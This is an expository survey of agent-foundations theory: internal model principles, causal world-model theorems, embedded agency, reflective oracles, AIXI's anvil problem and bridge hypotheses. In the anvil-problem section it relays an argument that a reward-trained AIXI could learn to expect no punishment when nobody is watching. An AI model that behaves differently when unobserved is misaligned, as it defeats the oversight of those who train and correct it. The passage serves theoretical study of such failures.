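A controller that sets u = −¼x settles where x = −4d/3, so a draught of 3 degrees leaves the room 4 degrees too cold. One that always adds 3 degrees cancels this draught exactly, but fails if the draught or the heater changes a little. A third controller keeps a running total m, sets u = m, and updates the total by the rule

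next m = m − ¼x

The total can stop changing only when x is 0, and by then m has reached 3. The same controller brings x to 0 for any steady draught.

The controller has copied the draught's rule of change, because the draught stays constant and so does the running total when there is no error. It has not necessarily copied the draught's value. If the heater delivers only 90% of the heat that the controller requests, x still goes to 0, but m settles at 3.33. If the draught rose and fell every day, a running total would not be enough, and the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

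This controller contains a model of the disturbance. It has no variable for how fast the room cools, and the principle doesn't require one. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Capucci and colleagues, 2025) interprets the principle in terms of beliefs.

In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) look for a condition that makes a robot's internal system mirror its environment as a whole. The condition must concern only the internal system, so that one could verify it without looking outside. They call it sufficiency and interpret it as the limit of minimizing surprise. They prove that it leads to an internal structure isomorphic to the environment's, or equivalent to it under bisimulation, which ignores differences between states that behave alike. However, sufficiency is a condition on prediction, not on success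 in a task. Flint's robot vacuum cleaner could keep a floor clean even if much of what it sensed still surprised it.

### Bets in a changing environment

A policy that always takes the same action succeeds only while that action remains best. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) therefore ask what an agent must know to do well when its environment changes.

Their agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision must not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility. For example, the agent may bet on a room's temperature but not change it by switching on a heater. There must also be no single decision that is best in every environment, which rules out tasks such as controlling a heater that should always be on.

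The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the others. Examples are fixing the heater at "on", swapping "on" and "off", or adding 2 degrees to a temperature. The changes also include mixtures, in which chance decides which intervention takes place. The agent learns which change or mixture applies but has no opportunity to practise under it. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and its own, and it must never exceed some bound δ:

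E[U | agent's policy] ≥ E[U | best policy] − δ

If δ is 0 for all mixtures of local interventions, then for almost all such tasks the agent's choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. The proof consists of a procedure for recovering them. Suppose the agent bets on whether the heated room is warm, winning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An observer who knows the stakes, and knows that the relevant variables are the heater and the room, can proceed as follows:

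1. Tell the agent that someone has switched the heater on. It bets on "warm".
2. Tell it that someone has also made the room cold by other means. It bets on "cold".
3. Tell it that the situation in step 1 holds with probability q and the situation in step 2 with probability 1 − q. Vary q and note where the bet changes.

In the mixture, the room is warm with probability q · P(warm | do(H = on)), and the bet changes when this equals 0.5. An optimal agent in the heated room changes its bet at q = 0.625, so P(warm | do(H = on)) = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the heater off gives a probability of 0. The two probabilities differ, so there is an arrow from the heater to the room.

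We can also work out from the bets how often the residents use the heater. Suppose they leave it on 75% of the time, so that the room is warm with probability 0.6 when nobody intervenes. We can recover the 0.6 from the agent's bets on a mixture of this case and one where someone has made the room cold. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 then gives 0.75, the fraction of the time the heater is on. The agent never bets on the heater, but it needs this information to bet well on the room under every change. For larger graphs, the procedure starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes.

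The agent with the chain h → t → s fails this test. It gives a warm room a probability of 0.9 when the heater is on, so it changes its bet at q = 0.556. The true probability of a warm room there is only 0.444, so the agent loses 0.11 in expected winnings by betting on "warm". An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.05 must change its bet somewhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, which puts the estimated probability of a warm room when the heater is on between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities generally grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Some weak arrows may then be impossible to recover. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

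The words "almost all" exclude tasks in which a variable has no effect on expected utility. For example, suppose a draught makes the temperature more variable without changing its average. If the agent's utility rises in proportion to the temperature, the draught will never affect the agent's decision. Richens and Everitt show that such cases occur only through an exact numerical coincidence. They also tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables, and measured how errors in the recovered graph and probabilities varied with the agent's regret.

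The theorem also limits how well an agent can bet if it has only watched. Without other assumptions, the agent may not be able to work out from watching the heater and the room which controls the other, so it can't be sure of betting well after someone switches the heater on.

Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. But a regulator usually changes the thing it regulates, and their theorem doesn't cover decisions that change the environment, though they expect it can be extended to them. The theorem also requires the agent to succeed under interventions on every variable in the environment, although they expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

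### Choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* studies agents that act on their surroundings. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other by choosing suitable actions. A world model here is an estimate of p for every combination of s, a and s′.

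The agent receives goals, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and the number of goals in a sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The theorem assumes that the agent's choices are not random, but it assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

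Suppose a heater's switch works with probability 0.9, and an observer wants to recover this number from the agent's behaviour. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves trying the switch 100 times, turning the heater off again between tries. It can achieve the goal in two ways:

- press a green button first, and then have the switch work at most k times
- press a red button first, and then have the switch work more than k times

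The agent cannot influence how often the switch works, so it should choose the more likely alternative. Its first action shows which one it has chosen.

| k | Probability of at most k successes | Probability of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.30 | 0.70 | red |
| 89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | red |
| 90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | green |
| 91 | 0.68 | 0.32 | green |

An optimal agent switches from red to green at k = 90, the median number of successes. Dividing 90 by the 100 tries gives an estimate of 0.9. The observer can repeat this for each action and state to complete the model.

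If p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two steps to the goal, and the first action adds one, so 100 tries require a depth of n = 201. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.032. The actual error is smaller here, because an agent with δ = 0.1 may choose the less likely alternative only if its probability is at least 90% of the other's, and no row of the table meets that condition. Such an agent must therefore also change at k = 90.

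Greater depth can compensate for frequent failure. If the agent is only guaranteed at least a tenth of the best possible chance of success, δ is 0.9 and the bound at depth 201 rises to 0.095, but at depth 2,001 it falls to 0.03. So even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must have an accurate model, provided its chance of success is not too far below the best possible.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. Suppose the switch starts a fire once in 1,000 tries. With δ = 0.1 and depth 201, the error bound is 0.0033, more than three times the probability of a fire. In 100 tries there will probably be no fire, so the agent always prefers the alternative with no fires, and the observer's estimate is 0. The agent could be competent by this definition without knowing that the switch can start a fire.

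A short-sighted agent, whose goals all concern only the next step, needs no model. To act optimally, it needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely. If it must turn on a heater at once and has two equally reliable switches, either choice is optimal, whether the switches work 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a range for p from such an agent's choices.

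They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then had them choose between goals. At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

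However, these agents were built around an explicit model. They estimated the probabilities from experience and used the estimates to choose actions. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the experimenters know is there, but it doesn't test Brooks's claim about agents without an explicit model.

The two theorems also recover different information about the environment. Suppose that at each step a lamp and a heater come on together. To plan how to reach a state, an agent needs the probability of each combination, but not whether one device switches on the other. It does need that causal information to predict what would happen if someone disconnected the lamp. As Richens and colleagues point out, adapting to changes in the environment can therefore require causal knowledge that pursuing new goals does not.

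### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Artificial life researchers build simple systems that behave like living things, and many of these systems perform tasks apparently without a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever an agent, including one of these systems, can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This holds whether the agent regulates its surroundings or its own internal state.

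A thermostat shows how an observer can find beliefs in a very simple device. Suppose the task is to keep a room between 18 and 22 °C. The temperature, always a whole number of degrees, rises by 1 degree a minute with the heater on and falls by 1 degree with it off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The observer can take each of its states to encode the belief that the room is at one of the temperatures from which the thermostat will succeed:

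| State of the thermostat | Belief about the room |
|---|---|
| Heating | between 18 and 21 °C |
| Not heating | between 19 and 22 °C |

If the thermostat's belief is true at one minute, its belief at the next minute is also true. For example, a room at 21 °C with the heater on warms to 22 °C. The thermostat then turns the heater off, and its new belief allows for 22 °C. The same construction works for any agent that succeeds, because an agent that will succeed from its current state will also succeed from the next one.

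This construction gives the heater that is always on a single belief, which allows for every kind of weather and never changes. Success therefore guarantees that an observer can attribute some belief to the agent, but that belief may contain no information. Even the thermostat's beliefs are vague, because it has the same belief after a reading of 22 °C as after one of 21 °C, although each reading would allow a more precise belief.

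*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the result of Virgo and colleagues to observers that are part of a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. It notes that agents with memory and only partial access to their environment violate the assumptions of the 1970 theorem. It describes the internal model in Virgo and colleagues' theorem as an outside observer's interpretation rather than an intrinsic representation. On that reading, Brooks could accept the newer theorem, since he denied only that agents need explicit representations.

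### What a recovered model does not settle

The models that Richens and his co-authors recover depend less on the observer. With a flexible enough alignment map, Sutter and colleagues could find almost any algorithm in a neural network, partly because the map could compute the algorithm itself. The procedure for the heater's switch cannot supply its own answer in this way, because it receives no information about how reliable the switch is. It only records where the agent changes from red to green, so a result of 0.9 must come from the agent's policy.

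But a policy can contain the information without any part of the agent serving as a model. Suppose an engineer knows that the switch works 90% of the time, calculates the best first action for every goal, and stores the answers in a table. An agent that follows the table behaves exactly like one that calculates its actions from a stored probability, so the procedure returns 0.9 for both. Changing the stored probability to 0.5 would change the second agent's choices, but the table contains no such number to change. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show what an agent knows or that it uses its model to plan. Researchers have to examine an agent's internal activity to find out which part of the agent carries the information.

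The procedure can also miss a model that the agent has. An agent might know exactly how reliable the switch is but plan badly, so that its choices don't reflect what it knows. If the agent's model is false but the agent plans well according to it, the same procedure recovers the false model. Richens and colleagues prove this by assuming that the agent has a model and pursues its goals almost as well as possible according to that model. The proof no longer assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so it doesn't guarantee that the model matches the world.

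Both theorems also take the world's variables as given. The observer tells the agent that someone has switched on the heater, or asks it to make the room warm, and assumes that the agent means the same things by "heater" and "room" as the observer does. With this assumption, the observer can miss the accidental match in the heated room, which can lead an agent asked to warm the room to heat only the sensor. The 2025 theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent sees the whole state of the environment. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent that sees only part of the state would have to learn about latent variables.

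The proofs also assume that the agent can always return to any state and try again. A physical agent can break, and it cannot then return to its earlier state to learn how likely the break was. The environment's states also don't include the agent's own policy or memory, so the recovered model can contain the probability that the switch works, but not the effect of a magnet on the agent's memory chip.

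## Whether a model can contain the agent that holds it

An agent that predicts what a magnet would do to its own memory chip needs a model that includes the chip. The chip also holds the model, so the model has to describe itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that modelling the world in every detail would require a self-model as big as the whole agent, and that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". A simple count of states supports their argument but proves less than they claim.

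### Counting states

Suppose the world consists of 40 switches, each on or off, and 10 of them make up the agent. The world has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about 1.1 trillion, and the agent has 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That is an average of 2³⁰, or about a billion, world states for each state of the agent, so no code can match the two sets of states one-to-one.

A 10-bit agent outside a 40-bit world would have the same problem, but an outside agent could in principle have more memory than it needs to record the world's state. An embedded agent can't, because any difference in its own state is also a difference in the world's state.

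The usual reply is that an agent only needs an exact description of the world it is in, not a separate state for every world that might have existed. That description can be short if the world is regular. Suppose the 40 switches form four rows of ten, one of which is the agent, and a law of nature keeps all four rows identical. The world then has only 1,024 possible states, one for each state of the agent. The agent now has enough states to match the world exactly, though its state may not count as a model, because it could never be wrong about anything.

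Nor does a self-description have to contain an endless series of smaller self-descriptions. Consider this instruction:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written in two parts so that anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction. The first part explains how to produce the second, which is a quotation that describes only the first. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that the same technique lets two programs have access to each other's code. An agent could likewise store a short program that generates the entire history of its world, including the agent.

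The agent's code within that program could be shorter than the code the agent runs, as long as the two behave identically. The agent might then have an exact model without recognizing itself in it, because no general procedure can determine whether two programs always behave alike.

So a reader of MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* was right to doubt that an exact model is always impossible. The counting argument shows only that there is a limit on how many worlds an agent can tell apart. An agent with 10 bits of memory can single out at most 1,024 of the trillion possible worlds, so no way of using that memory guarantees an exact model of whichever world the agent is in.

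An agent with a complete description of the world may still be unable to work out everything that follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, yet work out the consequences only roughly. If the agent has to run its model one step at a time, and each step takes at least as long as the step it simulates, the simulation can never reach a future state before the world does.

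### Learning when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict its observations well. Most guarantees that this works assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true. An embedded agent often lacks the room to store a true hypothesis.

One guarantee doesn't need the assumption. Suppose that a predictor pays a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits when something happens to which it gave probability p. Let π(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and h(e) the probability that h gives to a whole sequence of observations e. The agent's own probability for e is the sum of π(h) · h(e) over all hypotheses, so it is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives

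agent's total penalty ≤ penalty of h + log₂(1/π(h))

If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/8, the agent's total penalty is never more than 3 bits above that hypothesis's, however long the sequence. This holds whether or not the hypothesis is true, but only for the agent's own hypotheses.

The counting machine of Virgo and colleagues decides whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. If the coin is actually fair, both hypotheses are false, and the machine's count of heads minus tails wanders at random. The count will eventually pass any number in either direction and come back. The machine's belief depends only on that count, so it swings forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 96% chance that the odds favour one of them by at least 729 to 1.

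The machine's total penalty is still within 1 bit of the better hypothesis's. But that penalty is about 12,000 bits, compared with 10,000 for someone who knew that the coin was fair. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the belief settles on the 75% hypothesis instead of swinging, and the machine becomes ever more certain of a false hypothesis.

Adding a third hypothesis would solve either case, but an agent that is smaller than its world can't add every hypothesis it might need. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, estimates of averages, latent variables and causal structure can also be wrong. This weakens the results on identifiability, which show how to recover hidden causes only when the true model is among those the agent is considering.

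AIXI avoids part of the problem by giving some prior probability to every program. Its predictions are then nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, even if the world itself is not computable. No similar result exists for its actions. The known proofs that AIXI or its variants act well assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. AIXI can include every computable environment among its hypotheses only because it has far more computing power than any of them.

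To test a hypothesis, an agent also needs to know what the hypothesis predicts, which is difficult if it can't work out all the consequences. Giving the agent probabilities for mathematical statements, and letting it update them whenever it proves something, doesn't fully solve this problem. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so once again no hypothesis is correct, and the agent's beliefs can swing wildly as it proves more. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, sets a weaker standard. It protects the agent only from those sure-loss bets that someone could find with a limited amount of computation.

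Some people doubt that ideal theories can guide embedded agents at all. In the discussion of MIRI's text, one reader observed that under such theories, an agent should usually search through all practical strategies and follow the best, which is not itself a practical strategy. Another reader answered that nobody can search every line of play in chess to the end, but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. The first reader replied that the ideal alone doesn't explain which shortcuts are good, because many different shortcuts approach the same ideal. Similarly, many infinite series add up to π, but only some give a good estimate after ten terms.

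### An agent that does the opposite

Self-reference can make a correct model impossible even when the agent has plenty of memory. If an agent predicts whether it will switch on the heater and then does the opposite, its prediction is wrong whichever one it makes.

| Prediction | What the agent does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "I will switch it on" | leaves it off | no |
| "I will leave it off" | switches it on | no |

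Predicting a probability instead of a definite action doesn't help by itself. Suppose the agent predicts the probability p that it will switch the heater on, then switches it on if p is below 0.5 and leaves it off otherwise. Its prediction determines its action, so the correct value of p would be 1 or 0. But the agent leaves the heater off if it predicts 1 and switches it on if it predicts 0, so both predictions are wrong.

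Other people may deliberately make an agent's model wrong, even though few agents would do so themselves. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and choose a route that proves it wrong. The same conflict arises in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails of a coin. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players' choices followed from fixed programs and each could correctly predict the other, the player who was going to lose would always have shown the other side of the coin instead.

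Knowing the opponent's program doesn't resolve the conflict. If each player runs the other's program to see what it will do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues restore consistency by making some answers random. They give every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions that programs can't answer by themselves. The question O(M, p) is whether program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. Here M always finishes and returns 0 or 1, and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it always obeys three rules:

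- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

Now let M be the agent that does the opposite, where returning 1 means "heater on". M queries the oracle with O(M, 0.5) and returns 1 minus the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

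1. If 1 − q is above 0.5, the first rule requires the answer to be 1 every time. Then q is 1 and 1 − q is 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is below 0.5, the second rule requires the answer to be 0 every time. Then q is 0 and 1 − q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. The only remaining possibility is that 1 − q is exactly 0.5. The third rule then allows a random answer, and q = 0.5 is consistent.

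Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question at random with equal probabilities, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) confirms. The agent's model of itself is then correct in one sense, because the agent does switch the heater on half the time. It still can't know what it will do on any given occasion.

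Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such programs at once. They also show how an agent can use it to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of switching the heater on and leaving it off, both between 0 and 1. Define a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

The probability that E returns 1 is above 0.5 exactly when switching on is better. If u₁ is 0.8 and u₀ is 0.3, the probability is 0.75, so O(E, 0.5) returns 1 and the agent switches the heater on. The agent never has to simulate its surroundings, so it doesn't get stuck in a loop if they contain another agent that chooses in the same way. In Matching Pennies, two such agents each show heads half the time. In general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

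The oracle also helps an agent learn about other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why this is hard for two Bayesian players who each have a list of strategies the other might be using. The first player's best strategy may be missing from the second player's list. Adding it may change the second player's best strategy to one that is missing from the first player's list, and adding that one can change the first player's best strategy again. The players need lists that already contain the best strategies for anyone who uses those lists.

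Wyeth and colleagues construct such lists from programs with access to a reflective oracle. They prove that Bayesian players who know the rules of a game and play it repeatedly come close to a Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, a similar result holds for players who occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their current belief in it, and act on it for a while. But an equilibrium isn't always a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such players may betray each other forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

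No ordinary program can act as the reflective oracle these results require. For some of these oracles, a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answers, but nobody can tell along the way how close the current guess is. Demski and Garrabrant also object that agents with such an oracle still need unlimited processing power, and so know all the consequences of their beliefs.

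The agents must also share one oracle, and different oracles can lead to different behaviour. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, and another both keep right. The robots avoid each other because they consult the same oracle, but the theory doesn't explain how they came to share it. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for separate players. They think it makes more sense for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

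### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, but not which actions it will take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 framework from researchers at Google and elsewhere, has agents predict both. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent, and it learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else.

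An agent's own actions then become evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let r be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. Given that the agent cooperates, it expects 3r points. Given that it defects, it expects r + 5(1 − r). Cooperating therefore looks better whenever r is above 5/7. At r = 0.9, for example, the agent expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

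This calculation treats the agent's choice as something it observes. If the agent instead treats the choice as an intervention, do(cooperate) or do(defect), the copy's choice stays the same either way, and defecting always gains points. The framework includes an argument for the first calculation, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. But an agent can model itself without using that calculation. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents are also part of the worlds they model, and they treat their choices as interventions.

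The framework connects similar agents by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so it starts out more probable. To prevent endless loops of mutual prediction, the framework uses a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use that same predictor, and such a predictor provably exists. It is an alternative to reflective oracles, but the framework's ideal agents still start with a prior over all computable universes. They also record their history as a sequence of actions and percepts, so someone has already decided which events in the universe are the agent's observations.

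A simpler way to make AIXI predict itself is to use a single universal prior over programs to predict the combined sequence of its actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this approach, "joint AIXI", in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and show that it can fail to learn a simple rule. Suppose a light comes on whenever the agent presses a button and stays off otherwise. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever its sequence of presses. For some sequences, joint AIXI never learns it reliably, and the probability it gives to the light's correct state keeps falling short of 1 by more than some fixed amount.

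Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the button presses well, which may not be the ones that are right about the light. No program can compute the sequences of presses that cause this failure, but the same is true of AIXI's own actions. The agent's behaviour therefore lies outside its hypotheses, just as the fair coin lay outside those of the machine that considered only biased coins. Wyeth and Hutter assume a worst-case sequence of presses, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

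Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic computable environment, including the light, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. They consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, because its hypotheses include its own behaviour, but they see its assumption of unlimited computation as a serious limitation.

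### Is abstraction most of the problem?

John Wentworth claims that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to abstraction, by which he means discarding information while keeping the ability to answer some questions reliably. An agent smaller than its world has to abstract. He expects a theory of abstraction to explain how models at different levels of detail fit together and how goals carry over from an old model to a new one. To choose actions, the agent would also need a simplified causal model in which it can recognize its own decisions and work out what would happen if it chose differently.

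Wentworth offers this as an intuition, not a proof, and regards self-reference as the biggest obstacle. If a traffic map sends every driver down the quietest road, that road fills up and the map becomes wrong. The map could do better by recommending several roads at random, but it isn't clear what such a map should maximize. Wentworth hopes that a theory of ordinary maps, which don't affect what they describe, will settle this.

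Abram Demski doubts that maps without self-reference are the best place to start, because they allow many tempting simplifications that later turn out to be unusable. He is also unsure what kind of thing an embedded agent's beliefs should be. Reflective oracles preserve ordinary probabilities but are unrealistic. Logical induction is computable, but it looks quite different from ordinary probability and has so far given poor guidance for decisions.

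Demski also objects to how Wentworth treats time. Wentworth pictures an agent as a finite piece of a huge circuit that takes in information, computes, and produces one decision. Demski prefers to compare an agent to a flow through a fluid, because he thinks agents hardly ever arise without learning. Game theory describes the equilibrium that players might reach, but real players have to find it. He thinks a theory of embedded agents has to explain how they do, and why an agent should trust its future self, which will have learned things the present agent doesn't know.

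Wentworth replied that people recognized that cats pursue goals long before anyone understood evolution. He agreed that learning matters, but thought researchers need to know what a finite agent is before they can ask which processes produce one. Demski answered that cats learn too, and "don't get everything right on the first try". He conceded that researchers can learn little about finite problems from theories of long-run learning, and he encouraged Wentworth to continue with abstraction if he was making progress. So they disagree partly about what to study first.

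The agent that does the opposite of what it predicts is a difficult case for Wentworth's claim. Its prediction and its action each take one bit, so it has enough memory for an exact model but still can't predict its action correctly. Discarding information doesn't help unless the agent stops asking what it will do. Wentworth could accept this, because his theory is about which questions a map can answer, and this might not be one of them. But an agent planning for tomorrow has to assume something about what it will do then, so it can't always avoid that question.

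## Finding the agent and its observations in the modelled world

An agent that plans for tomorrow also has to consider whether it will still exist then. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI can't do this and would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. The wiki page *Anvil Problem* is named after his example.

### The anvil problem

One of the programs AIXI considers might simulate a workshop with an anvil on a shelf, and correctly predict that the camera image goes black when the anvil falls on the computer. But no program can predict that AIXI will then stop choosing actions. As *Anvil Problem* explains, AIXI's definition assumes that it will keep choosing the best action until the end of the period it plans for. A program that stops returning observations and rewards comes closest to predicting death. But in the discussion of his essay *The Problem with AIXI*,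 Bensinger (2014) says that such a program describes the end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world that continues without AIXI.

The essay is a dialogue in which Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, proposes repairs. The first is a device that scans the computer's transistors and feeds their states to AIXI as extra observations. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings, but would still expect its future actions to come from an intact memory. Xia also suggests punishing AIXI a little more with each step it takes towards a cliff. Bensinger answers that this teaches AIXI to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar threats. AIXI may also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. If it notices that punishments come only when a hand is near a button, it will expect none when nobody is watching.

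One reader objected that children make the same kind of mistake, and said that only constant supervision had saved their own children from serious injury. According to Bensinger, a newborn lacks data about danger, but AIXI's starting assumptions exclude the truth, so more data can't correct them. Another reader imagined AIXI running on several linked machines in different places. Whenever someone destroyed one, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or act there, and it could learn to protect the others.

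One hypothesis available to AIXI is that once the anvil falls, the observations are blank, the reward is always zero, and no action makes any difference. An agent that accepted this would avoid anvils as if it understood death, although its model would still wrongly include an agent choosing actions after the anvil had fallen. It is hard to give AIXI a reason to accept the hypothesis, because its own destruction leaves it no data to learn from. *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that carefully redefining AIXI's behaviour after actions it would not have chosen itself may be enough in practice.

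The world can also affect an agent without damaging it. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten using a code that takes a very long calculation to find. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. In AIXI's framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions. Two agents that crack the box with the same code must therefore get the same reward, even if one overheated while calculating the code and the other already knew it.

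### Bridge hypotheses

A physicist's model can include computers, anvils and heat because it describes the world from no particular point of view. For the same reason, it predicts no observations until someone specifies where the observer is. A bridge hypothesis provides this information as a rule connecting states of the modelled world to the agent's own observations. The agent can revise this rule in light of evidence.

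Designers could instead build in a fixed rule, but they would need to know the true physics in advance. Soares notes that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of past centuries and argues that a theory of learning should not assume present-day physics is correct.

For example, consider a world of nine tiles, each black or white. Every minute, the colours in each row move one tile to the right, and the colour at the right end moves to the left end. The world starts like this:

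| Row | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | black | white | white |
| Middle | black | black | white |
| Bottom | white | white | black |

An agent in this world has a single input, which is either on or off. It knows the starting colours and the law of motion, and it has observed "on" at minute 0 and "off" at minute 1. At least three bridges fit:

| Bridge | Minute 0 | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 |
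|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On" means the top-left tile is black | on | off | off | on |
| "On" means the middle-left tile is black | on | off | on | on |
| "On" means the bottom-left tile is white | on | off | on | on |

The agent knows everything about the physics of its world and still can't predict its next observation. If it sees "off" at minute 2, only the top-left bridge remains possible. If it sees "on", the other two bridges remain, and the agent can never tell them apart by watching, because the bottom row is always the middle row with the colours swapped. It could tell them apart by painting the bottom-left tile.

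Suppose the agent adopts the top-left bridge, which predicts "off" for minute 5, but the agent sees "on". It can change its physics and assume that the tile spontaneously turned black, or change its bridge and assume that the tile was white and the sensor misfired. With either change, the agent predicts "on" at minute 6 and "off" at minute 7. If it changed its physics, the extra black colour would have travelled around the row and returned at minute 8, so it predicts "on" for that minute. If it changed its bridge, it predicts "off".

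An agent can therefore keep its physics simple by making its bridge more complicated, or the reverse. A bridge of unlimited complexity could connect the agent's observations to the successive states of a rock, as in Putnam's argument. The agent needs to penalize complexity in both its physical hypotheses and its bridge hypotheses, and *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that it might not penalize the two in the right proportion. The essay also warns that a bridge designed for one kind of brain may fail after the brain expands onto new hardware.

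Bridge hypotheses, unlike AIXI, can express the physical conditions under which an agent has no observations at all. In the discussion of *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a participant points out that a complete bridge for a mortal agent has to include these conditions. The agent can't learn them by dying, but it can watch an anvil crush a similar machine and apply the result to itself, much as Bensinger expects to learn about an untried drug from its effects on other brains.

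*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* argues that even in a purely physical world, an agent needs separate rules for its own observations, because learning requires something that supplies new information and something that changes in response. An agent without the first has only memories that never change, one without the second has no expectations, and one with both but no link between them collects data it never uses. The essay mentions one possible exception, updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance what to do for every possible input, by considering the effects of each choice on all the worlds it cares about, rather than revising hypotheses as it goes.

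Kosoy and Appel raise a different objection in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, that bridges are too complicated. A rule connecting quantum fields to a camera's pixels probably takes longer to describe than the laws of physics. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses then has little reason to expect to be a robot rather than a clump of dust in space, because bridges to the two take about equally long to describe.

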